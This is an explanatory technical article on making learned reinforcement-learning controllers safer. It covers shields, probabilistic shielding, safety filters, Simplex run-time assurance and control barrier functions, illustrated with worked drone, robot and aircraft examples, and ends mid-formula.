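# Making Learned Controllers More Conservative: Shields, Safety Filters, Retraining and Their Cost to Performance

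## What a learned controller is and what it means to make it more conservative

A learned controller is a program that controls a machine or process using a rule learned in training rather than one written by an engineer. It may fly a drone, drive a car, move a robot arm or set the dose of a drug. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each and shifts toward the actions that scored well. Making such a controller more conservative means getting it to take fewer or smaller risks of failure, even when a riskier action would score higher.

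Control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers both work on learned controllers, but they use different terms. Control engineers refer to a controller and the "plant" it acts on. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning researchers call the same pair the agent and the environment. The controller's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, and in modern systems the policy is usually a neural network.

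### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; a reward $r(s, a)$ for each action in each state; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. The state must therefore include everything relevant to what happens next. For example, a drone's state must include its speed as well as its position.

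A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the reward that the policy collects along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps as 0.84, so the discount favours speed. In a task of fixed length $\gamma$ can be 1, and the return is then the sum of the rewards. Training looks for the policy with the highest return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and the policy. In this objective, a crash differs from a slow delivery only in the reward assigned to each.

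### A drone with three routes

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between safety and performance. A drone has to deliver a parcel and can take any of three routes. A delivery earns 20 points. Each step in the planned route subtracts 1 point, even if the drone crashes before reaching it. Some cells on the map are exposed to wind, and the drone has a 3% chance of crashing in each exposed cell it enters. If it crashes, it does not earn the 20 points. The drone cannot leave a route after starting it, so its only decision is which route to take.

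| Route | Steps | Exposed cells | Chance of a crash | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 6 | 2 | 5.91% | 12.8 |
| Middle | 8 | 1 | 3% | 11.4 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |

The short route has a crash risk of $1 - 0.97^2 = 5.91\%$ and an expected return of $20 \times 0.9409 - 6 = 12.8$. This is an average over flights that return 14 if the drone arrives and −6 if it crashes. The detour always returns 10.

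If training on this reward succeeds, the policy will take the short route and crash on about 59 flights in every thousand. The short route is the correct choice under this reward because, compared with the detour, it saves 4 points of flying and loses 1.18 points to expected crashes (5.91% of 20). A more conservative policy would take the middle route, which lowers expected return by 1.4 points, or the detour, which lowers it by 2.8.

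### Why training for reward gives no assurance of safety

Safety is a problem even before the policy is finished, because a learning program finds out what an action does mostly by trying it. A common scheme is to take the best action known so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which uses drones as its running example, Bista (2026) notes that a real drone cannot freely crash thousands of times to learn.

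*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows the pattern in simulation. In one task, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In a second task, it had to circle fast inside a walled square. One baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trained on the task reward. The only deterrent was that the first violation ended the episode, which cut off all further reward. The total number of violations rose early in training, then levelled off as the policy improved. The policy learned to avoid violations by committing them, which does no harm in a simulator.

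Once training is over, the random trials can stop and the policy takes the actions it rates best. These actions are still not guaranteed to be safe. One reason is that a policy that maximises expected return will take a risk whenever the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a simulation in which a delivery drone flew between buildings in a wind that had a 5% chance of pushing it off course in each cell. Although the reward included a penalty for collisions, the drone trained without any safeguard settled on the shortest and narrowest path, where its risk of hitting a building was relatively high.

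Raising the penalty helps, but someone has to decide how large it should be. Bista writes the reward for a fleet of drones that provide wireless coverage as a weighted sum that adds service quality and subtracts energy use, collisions and broken rules. The trained policy may break the rules if the safety weights are too low, and the drones save their batteries but provide poor service if the energy weight is too high.

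Averaging is a separate problem, because a policy can have an excellent expected return even if a few episodes end in disaster. A cost limit, which caps expected harm during training, has the same weakness. Oh and colleagues object that it still permits rare catastrophes on individual runs, as long as the average stays under the cap.

The network's ratings of actions are estimates fitted to the states visited in training, and they may be badly wrong in other states. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an introduction for control engineers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) judge that the complexity of neural controllers often rules out rigorous guarantees about them. They cite the threshold at which commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable", which is one in a billion flight hours. High returns in a simulator do not establish that a network's failure rate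 is that low.

### The safe set and the safe actions

To restrict a policy sensibly, an engineer has to know which states to keep it out of. These include states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but no action can prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but it will hit the wall in about 14 thousandths of a second. A controller that checks only whether the rule holds now will detect the problem too late to prevent the collision.

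A state is recoverable if the car can still stop before it reaches the wall. A car at speed $v$ that can brake at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 100 miles per hour (44.7 metres per second), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 125 metres. A state with less room than this is unrecoverable, even though the wall may still look far away. At exactly 125 metres the only acceptable action is full braking, while at 500 metres nearly any action is acceptable for the next moment.

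Oh and colleagues state the general version. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of failure states. The safe set $\Omega^*$ is the largest set of states outside $\mathcal{F}$ with the property that, from every state in it, some action is certain to keep the system in the set. The safe actions in a state $s$ are then

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : \text{every state that can follow } s \text{ under } a \text{ lies in } \Omega^*\}.$$

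The definition reduces safety over the whole future to a check on each step. If the system starts inside $\Omega^*$ and takes any safe action, the next state is also in $\Omega^*$, so it too has a safe action, and the argument repeats for as long as the system runs. Avoiding $\mathcal{F}$ at each step does not give the same guarantee, because, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, that constraint may at some point become impossible to satisfy. Control theorists call the largest safe set the viability kernel. Using the largest set matters in practice because a smaller safe set also keeps the system safe but forbids some harmless actions.

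The definition is strict when chance plays a part, because a single possible bad outcome disqualifies an action. For the drone at its starting point, only the detour is safe. A drone that takes the short route leaves the safe set at its first step, even though it has a 94% chance of arriving. Many real tasks have no completely safe option like the detour. A drone that shares the sky with erratic aircraft, for example, cannot rule out a collision. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a weaker test, which an action passes if the chance of failure within a set number of steps, assuming the most careful behaviour afterwards, is at or below a threshold. At a threshold of 3% the drone can also take the middle route, and at 6% it can take any of the three.

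Both versions depend on a description of the machine and its surroundings. On ice, the car above brakes at perhaps 1 metre per second squared and needs a kilometre to stop. A safe set computed for dry road would then include hundreds of metres of road from which the car cannot avoid a crash.

### Three moments at which a policy can be tightened

Engineers can restrict a learned controller during training, at deployment, or after deployment once something has gone wrong. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as getting as much reward as possible while satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment", which covers the first two stages.

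A policy is still changing during training, so it can adapt to restrictions that engineers impose then. These restrictions also protect the hardware while the program explores, but they limit the experience it gains. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that visiting unsafe states can help a program learn its task, and that a tight restriction may keep it from finding the best policy.

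Engineers usually freeze the policy at deployment, so any new caution has to come from outside it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes how a separate enforcement mechanism can hold a general-purpose policy within a narrower range of operation that engineers have validated. The mechanism does not have to be designed around how the policy works. Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which a human pilot plays the role of the policy. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This required neither retraining the pilot nor modeling what a pilot might do. However, if a frozen policy takes no account of the restriction,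 it may keep proposing the forbidden action while the safeguard keeps replacing it. Oh and colleagues cite earlier control studies in which this made the system oscillate.

Failures after deployment provide evidence that the designers lacked. Suppose the drone operator finds from flight records that exposed cells carry a 6% risk of a crash, twice what the map assumed. The short route now fails on 11.6% of flights and its expected return drops to 11.7, which is still the highest of the three (the middle route falls to 10.8, and the detour stays at 10). Retraining on the same reward with better data would therefore not change the drone's route. To make the drone safer, the operator has to change something other than the risk estimate, such as the penalty for a crash or the list of permitted routes.

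### The approaches and what divides them

Engineers can make a learned controller more conservative in broadly three ways. They can add a safeguard outside the policy that checks each proposed action and blocks or changes those that fail. A shield does this using a finite model of the environment, and a safety filter does it for continuous commands such as a steering angle. Engineers can instead retrain the policy, with heavier penalties or a cost limit, so that it proposes fewer risky actions. Or they can start from a trusted policy, whose risk they already know and accept, and limit how far the new policy can depart from it.

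Advocates of these approaches disagree about how much caution reduces performance. Oh and colleagues argue that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent, while much earlier work treats it as unavoidable. A policy that has always had a safeguard may also be reckless without one. It is unclear whether limits should tighten or relax as the controller gains experience. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows for both, with a threshold that tightens when the controller's new behaviour comes close to unsafe regions and relaxes as the controller becomes more proficient.

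## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield computed from a model

A shield suits tasks that engineers can describe with a finite model, such as a drone moving between the cells of a map. They use the model to compute which actions the shield allows in each state.

The argument for shields is that they separate safety from the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a driverless car. Engineers can write exact rules requiring it to stop at red lights and obey the speed limit. They cannot easily specify how to reach a destination quickly while driving as smoothly as a particular passenger likes, so they leave that to training. The shield enforces the rules and the reward covers the task, so safety no longer depends on how heavily the reward penalizes a crash.

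The proof of safety depends only on the rules and the model, so it holds whatever the neural network has learned, and the shield protects the machine from the start of training. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation, so it does not change the behavior of a policy that already keeps the rules. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a deep network that played the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images alone. They treated the network as a black box. The shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers from the simulator and enforced two rules about when to surface, which the submarine never broke.

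Shielding is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relates it to supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987. In that theory, a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one. Shielding also draws on runtime enforcement, the practice of correcting a program's behaviour while it runs. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and three co-authors showed how to generate shields automatically for reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted these shields to learned policies.

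### The safety game

To compute a shield, engineers need a precise statement of the rules and a model of what can happen after each action. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank whose controller opens and closes an inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new position for three seconds to limit wear. In the model, between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open. The model does not include how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the policy has to learn.

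The next step is to treat the task as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses an action, and the environment chooses any outcome the model permits, however unlikely. The controller wins if it never breaks a rule. Each state of the game includes the water level and, because one rule concerns timing, the time since the last switch.

An algorithm then searches backward from failure. It starts with the set of failure states, $D_0 = \mathcal{F}$, and repeatedly adds the states from which the environment can force the controller into the set:

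$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \text{for every action } a, \text{ some state that can follow } s \text{ under } a \text{ lies in } D_k\}.$$

The search stops when a round adds no states. Game theorists call the remaining states the winning region. This region is the safe set $\Omega^*$ of the previous section, computed for this model, and the shield allows exactly the actions that section defines as safe. The search takes time proportional to the size of the game.

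The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out, which would fill a tank that already held 94 litres. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed while up to 3 litres drain away.

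On the delivery drone's map from the previous section, the first round adds the cells just before each exposed cell, because the drone's only move from there may end in a crash. Later rounds add the earlier cells of the short and middle routes, so at the starting point the shield allows only the detour.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield blocks no more than it has to. Each blocked action could lead to a broken rule in some environment consistent with the model, whatever the controller does next. As with the car on ice, the guarantee fails if the model is wrong. The game counts any event that contradicts the model as a win for the controller, so after such an event the shield allows every action.

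### Allowing a small risk

A shield computed from the safety game may block nearly every action, because a one-in-a-million gust counts as much in the game as a daily one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the worst case with probabilities.

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of failure within $h$ steps of state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is a failure state. Otherwise $x_0(s) = 0$, and for longer horizons

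$$q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s'), \qquad x_h(s) = \min_a q_h(s,a).$$

Here $q_h(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ now and the safest available actions later. Under the test in the previous section, the shield allows $a$ if this risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The computation starts at $h = 0$ and proceeds to larger $h$, and its running time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

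The horizon is finite because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over an unlimited run. Engineers may set it to the length of the mission or the life of the battery. A horizon of ten steps covers all three of the drone's routes. Just before the second exposed cell of the short route, the lowest achievable risk is 0.03. From the start of that route until just before the first exposed cell, it is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.0591$. The shield therefore blocks the short route with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, and also blocks the middle one with $\varepsilon = 0$.

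A fixed threshold can leave the controller with no allowed action. If the detour closed and the threshold were 2%, the shield would block both remaining routes. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows $a$ if $\delta \cdot q_h(s,a) \le x_h(s)$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. With the detour closed, the safest remaining route carries a 3% risk, and the shield allows the short route for any $\delta$ up to 0.507.

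The relative rule can be too strict when a completely safe action exists. With the detour open, the right-hand side is 0, so any $\delta$ above 0 blocks every route that carries a risk, however small. A common alternative keeps the fixed threshold and adds a fallback. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) allows the safest action when none meets the threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions within a small margin of the safest.

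### Risk that adds up over a run

A probabilistic shield limits the risk of each choice, which is different from limiting the risk of the whole run. For example, suppose the short route has an exit between its two exposed cells. After the first cell, the drone can either continue straight or turn onto a sheltered path to the destination.

At the start, the shield now rates the short route at 3%, because a careful drone would cross one exposed cell and then take the exit. This meets the threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.03$, so the shield allows it. If the drone survives the first cell and reaches the exit, going straight on also carries a 3% risk, and the shield allows that too. A drone that crosses both exposed cells therefore passes every check but has a 5.91% chance of crashing during the flight. On a route with ten exposed cells and an exit after each, the same shield would allow a total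 risk of 26%.

Training for return makes this outcome likely. If the exit adds even one step, the drone loses 1 point, while crossing the second exposed cell loses it only 0.6 points in expected crashes. Adding the safe exit has therefore made the shielded drone more dangerous, because without it the shield would have blocked the short route. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices may violate the safety rule with high probability. They considered assuming the worst later choices instead of the best, which would give a firm guarantee but can block every action in some states.

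In this literature, a permissive policy is a set of allowed choices that keeps the total risk of a run within the limit. For the drone, it could allow the first exposed cell and then require the exit, which holds the risk of the flight to 3%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* prefers the shield's approach because permissive policies are hard to compute and restrict a controller for risks it has already survived. A drone at the exit faces a risk of only 3%, whatever it flew through earlier. But with the shield, an operator who promised at most 30 crashes in a thousand flights will see about 59. If the limit is a promise about whole runs, the safeguard has to count past risk.

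Risk is hard for a shield to count because the shield observes only the run that actually happens. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks for which no shield can both enforce the limit on every policy and leave unchanged every policy that already respects it. The paper's example has five states and a risk limit of 50%. Chance sends the controller to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one.

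A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the two rooms respects the limit. A shield that never blocks such a policy must allow the fatal action in each room, so it also allows a policy that takes it in both rooms and always fails. When the controller is in the first room, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the second.

Heck and colleagues offer shields that give up one of the two properties. Their optimistic shield starts with a budget, which is the risk limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. At each step it deducts the extra risk of the chosen action over the safest one, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. For the drone with the exit and a 3% limit, the budget is 0.03, and the first exposed cell uses all of it. Going straight on would add $0.97 \times 0.03 = 0.0291$, for a total of 0.0591, so the shield forces the drone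 to take the exit. In the two-room example, however, this shield allows both fatal actions, because its calculation in each room treats the policy as behaving perfectly in the other.

Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room, so it does enforce the limit. In their experiments, it allowed the same actions as a shield with no tolerance for risk. They also describe an intermediate shield that starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the policy has proposed. It adds each choice to the allowed set if even the riskiest policy possible under the enlarged set would stay within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log. In the two-room example, the shield allows whichever fatal action comes first and keeps the other blocked.

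Other researchers build the budget into the task. *ProSh* (2025) adds to each state the expected harm that the policy is still allowed to cause from there. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs a modified decision process in which every memoryless policy, one that depends only on the current state, keeps the risk of the whole run within the limit. *RECREG* (2026) gives each time step its own allowance and proves that the total risk stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit. An operator who accepts a 6% risk per flight could allow 3% for each exposed cell.

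### Masking, replacement and projection

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. In post-shielding, the policy chooses freely, and the shield overrides the choice if it is not allowed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of changing the action.

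Masking is the method used in pre-shielding. It sets the probability of each blocked action to zero and scales up the others in proportion:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \text{ allowed in } s} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for each allowed action } a.$$

In replacement, the shield leaves the policy unchanged and substitutes an allowed action whenever the policy proposes a blocked one. The substitute may be a random allowed action or a fixed fallback, such as braking. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first allowed one.

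Projection replaces the proposed action with the closest allowed one. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for a steering angle but not for a choice among routes. Projection is therefore used mainly in safety filters.

The choice of method affects what the controller does even when the same actions are blocked. Suppose a half-trained drone policy picks the short route 70% of the time, the middle route 20% and the detour 10%, and a shield blocks the short route.

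| Method | Short | Middle | Detour | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 70% | 20% | 10% | 12.3 |
| Masking | 0% | 67% | 33% | 10.9 |
| Replacement by a random allowed route | 0% | 55% | 45% | 10.8 |
| Replacement by the detour | 0% | 20% | 80% | 10.3 |

Masking preserves the policy's two-to-one preference for the middle route over the detour. A fixed fallback reverses this preference because it replaces every blocked action with the detour. During training, the drone therefore also gathers most of its experience on the detour.

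The choice between the methods often depends on practical constraints. Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, and the safeguard has to check every action in every state. Replacing unsafe actions with a fixed fallback requires checking only the proposed action, and Krasowski and colleagues regard it as the only feasible option when time is very short. Post-shielding also works with a frozen policy that was not designed to work with a shield.

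If engineers use post-shielding during training, they have to decide what the policy should learn from an override. Suppose the policy proposes the short route and the shield sends the drone on the detour. Engineers can penalise the short route or credit it with the detour's return of 10. Crediting it teaches the policy that proposing the short route is harmless, which is true only while the shield is running. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even with a penalty, the finished policy may propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to keep running after training.

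### How large the model can be

The number of states in the model grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. Five vehicles on a map of 100 cells have 10 billion possible combinations of positions, before the model includes speed or battery charge. Shields are practical for such tasks only if engineers can leave most of the detail out of the model.

Jansen and colleagues did this for the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where ghosts chase a player who collects dots in a maze. A full model of one maze has about $10^{50}$ states, mostly because it records which dots remain. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so they can be left out, which reduces the model to about $10^{12}$ states. The researchers then looked only ten steps ahead, calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results, which left many models of about a million states each. The largest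 maze needed about 270,000 such calculations, which took about six hours on one processor core.

The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from gradually surrounding the player. In the largest maze, the player won almost no games with or without the shield.

Published estimates of how far shields can scale differ widely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the limit at billions of states, while Krasowski and colleagues judge that the original method of Alshiekh and colleagues suits only small state spaces. These estimates are compatible because the larger figure depends on simplifying the model, as was done for *Pac-Man*. Engineers may be able to simplify very little when many moving objects interact closely.

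Könighofer and colleagues reduce the work by calculating risks while the controller runs, and only for situations it is about to reach. For example, a service robot that has just entered a corridor will not choose its next direction until it reaches the far end. While it travels, the shield can work out where the other robots might be when it arrives and how risky each direction would be. This avoids computing a huge table in advance, but the calculation is not guaranteed to finish in time, so the method suits only machines that can safely wait.

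Building the model takes much of the effort. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields to the expertise in formal methods that modelling requires, and presents a version of the tool Tempest meant to reduce the expertise needed. Errors in the model carry over to the shield. If the real risk in each exposed cell is 6% but the model puts it at 3%, a shield with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ will allow the middle route at twice the intended risk. Some shields compensate for uncertain probabilities by assuming the worst plausible values.

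### Running the shield only where the policy may fail

Even after engineers have computed a shield, checking every action takes time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Particle World, a simulation in which a policy steers past obstacles to a target. The shield prevented all collisions, but it multiplied computing time by 31 to 40, partly because they gave the shield 1,000 logical formulas. Most of the checking changed nothing, since the shield overrode only 5% to 11% of actions.

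Switching the shield off where the policy is already safe would reduce overhead, but ordinary testing cannot establish where that is. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and selected the five best, none of which collided in 100 random trials. Formal verification, which mathematically checks a network's behavior for every input in a given range, still found inputs for which each of the five would cause a collision. A hundred trials can easily miss rare failures. A policy that collides on average once in 300 trials has a 72% chance of completing 100 without a collision.

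The method uses verification to decide where the shield should run. A sampling program first divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which are safe. The verification tool Marabou then checks each region rated safe, and any that fail are added to the unsafe ones. Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, too many to look up quickly at each step, so a clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions still cover every unsafe input but may also include some safe ones, which makes the shield run more often than necessary. When the policy is in use, the shield runs only if the current input falls in one of the merged regions.

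In Particle World, this kept the shield off 55% to 71% of the time and cut computing time to 13 to 22 times that of the unshielded policy. Verifying each policy before deployment took about two hours on a computing cluster. In a second task, a robot navigated an unknown arena using only its own sensors. The shield was active 62% of the time for one policy and 1.3% for another. Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification in that task to save time, so the guarantee there is based on sampling and is only probabilistic.

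Using verified regions also gives up one of the original advantages of shields. An ordinary shield depends only on the rules and the model, so engineers can replace or retrain the policy without changing the shield. The verified regions apply to one particular network, so engineers have to recompute them whenever its weights change.

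## Correcting continuous commands with a safety filter

Robots and vehicles have continuous states and take continuous commands, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, while a shield requires finite lists of states and commands. Engineers can divide each range into steps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers, so 100 steps for each gives $10^{12}$ states, without counting its tilt. A coarser grid has fewer states but blocks more harmless commands, because the shield has to treat each cell as if it were its worst state.

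A safety filter uses the machine's equations of motion. It takes the state $x$ and the policy's proposed command $u_{\text{prop}}$, and outputs the command $u$ that the machine carries out. Similar commands have similar effects, so many filters can correct an unsafe command slightly by projecting it onto the nearest safe one, whereas a shield would block it.

Safety filters have largely the same advantages as shields. One filter can serve any policy, and it intervenes only when it has to. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore test a new policy on real hardware without first proving anything about it, however complex it is. They also caution that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in a policy but cannot replace that confidence. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, add that keeping a machine safe is generally easier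 than controlling it well.

### Switching to a backup controller

Aerospace engineers call safeguards of this kind run time assurance. One common design, the Simplex architecture, pairs the policy with a simple backup controller and a switch:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{prop}}) \in \Omega \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $F(x, u)$ is the predicted next state, $u_b(x)$ is the backup controller's command, and $\Omega$ is a set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the backup controller runs. The filter passes the proposed command if it keeps the machine in $\Omega$, and otherwise uses the backup controller's command, which does.

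Engineers may compute $\Omega$ in advance, but this takes too much computation for complex machines. The filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state. It passes the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. For example, a car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The simulation is usually fast enough to run at every step, though its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

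The system that rescued the F-16 student pilot always flies the same recovery, with a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and starts it when the predicted path enters a buffer around the terrain. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false activation.

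A 1995 study tested how late the system could activate by having pilots dive toward the ground and pull up at their own comfort threshold. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider an activation a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can choose between a normal buffer and a smaller one for low flying, which gives less protection. The buffer's size determines how conservative the system is, whether a person or software is flying.

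Simplex filters can be too conservative because they test whether the backup manoeuvre is safe, when the safety of the policy's own plan may be what matters. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify this as a weakness of the whole family. For example, a delivery robot whose backup manoeuvre is to stop may have ample time to cross a road, but stopping halfway would leave it in traffic. A filter that checks whether the robot can take one more step and then stop safely will therefore never let it cross.

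The gatekeeper method reduces the problem by checking many switching times. If it finds that the robot can follow its policy for six seconds and then stop safely on the far pavement, it allows the crossing. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where the one-step check does, and possibly in more. However, the filter has to predict the policy's behaviour and the traffic for six seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

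Separate filters for separate hazards can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. A system that handles the most urgent hazard first may avoid the ground by crossing the geofence. An integrated filter could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

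### Control barrier functions

A Simplex filter does nothing until the last moment and then hands over completely. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene gradually. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ is never decreasing at the boundary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace how later researchers extended this to a condition that applies throughout the set:

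$$\dot h(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (In the general theory, any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\alpha h$.) Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Closer in, it has to fall more slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the policy's:

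$$u = \arg\min_{u' \in U} \lVert u' - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x, u') \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of commands the machine can carry out. For many machines $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every control step. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

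Consider a robot that drives toward a wall and must stay at least 1 metre away. If its distance from the wall is $d$, then $h = d - 1$, the remaining margin. Suppose the policy commands the speed $v$ directly. Then $\dot h = -v$, and the condition becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \alpha (d - 1).$$

The filter passes speeds below the limit and reduces higher speeds to the limit. At 3 metres from the wall, the margin is 2 metres, so the limit is 1 metre per second with $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and 0.5 metres per second with $\alpha = 0.25$ per second. If the policy always proposes a speed above the limit, the margin shrinks as $2e^{-\alpha t}$ and falls to 0.5 metres after $\ln 4 / \alpha$ seconds.

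| α (per second) | Speed limit 3 m from the wall | Speed limit 1.5 m from the wall | Time from 3 m to 1.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.4 s |
| 0.5 | 1 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 2.8 s |
| 0.25 | 0.5 m/s | 0.125 m/s | 5.5 s |

Engineers can therefore make a frozen policy more conservative by lowering a single number, $\alpha$. How much this slows the robot depends on the task. If the policy never drives faster than 0.4 metres per second, the filter leaves its commands unchanged until the robot is 2.6 metres from the wall at $\alpha = 0.25$, or 1.8 metres at $\alpha = 0.5$. The delay is much greater if the robot has to work right at the 1-metre line. Starting from 3 metres, it needs 10.6 seconds to get within a centimetre of the line at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 21.2 seconds at $\alpha = 0.25$.

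The slower setting can make the robot safer when the model is wrong, although under the model the robot never crosses the line at either value. A robot that follows the limit must decelerate at $\alpha^2 (d-1)$, which at 3 metres is 0.5 metres per second squared for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.125 for $\alpha = 0.25$. If a slippery floor limits braking to 0.2, a robot with $\alpha = 0.5$ that starts braking there at 1 metre per second needs 2.5 metres to stop and ends up half a metre past the line. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the robot stays behind the line because the deceleration it needs is within what the floor allows.

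The condition also brings the robot back if something pushes it over the line. At 0.9 metres from the wall, $h$ is $-0.1$, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the robot must back away at 5 centimetres per second or more. Ames and colleagues consider this valuable in practice because noise and modelling errors may force a real machine out of its safe set.

### Where barrier functions fail

The hard part is finding $h$. Most vehicles cannot set their speed directly, only their acceleration. The acceleration command does not appear in the rate of change of $d - 1$, so the filter has nothing to correct. A function that works for a robot with maximum braking $b$ is

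$$h = d - 1 - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

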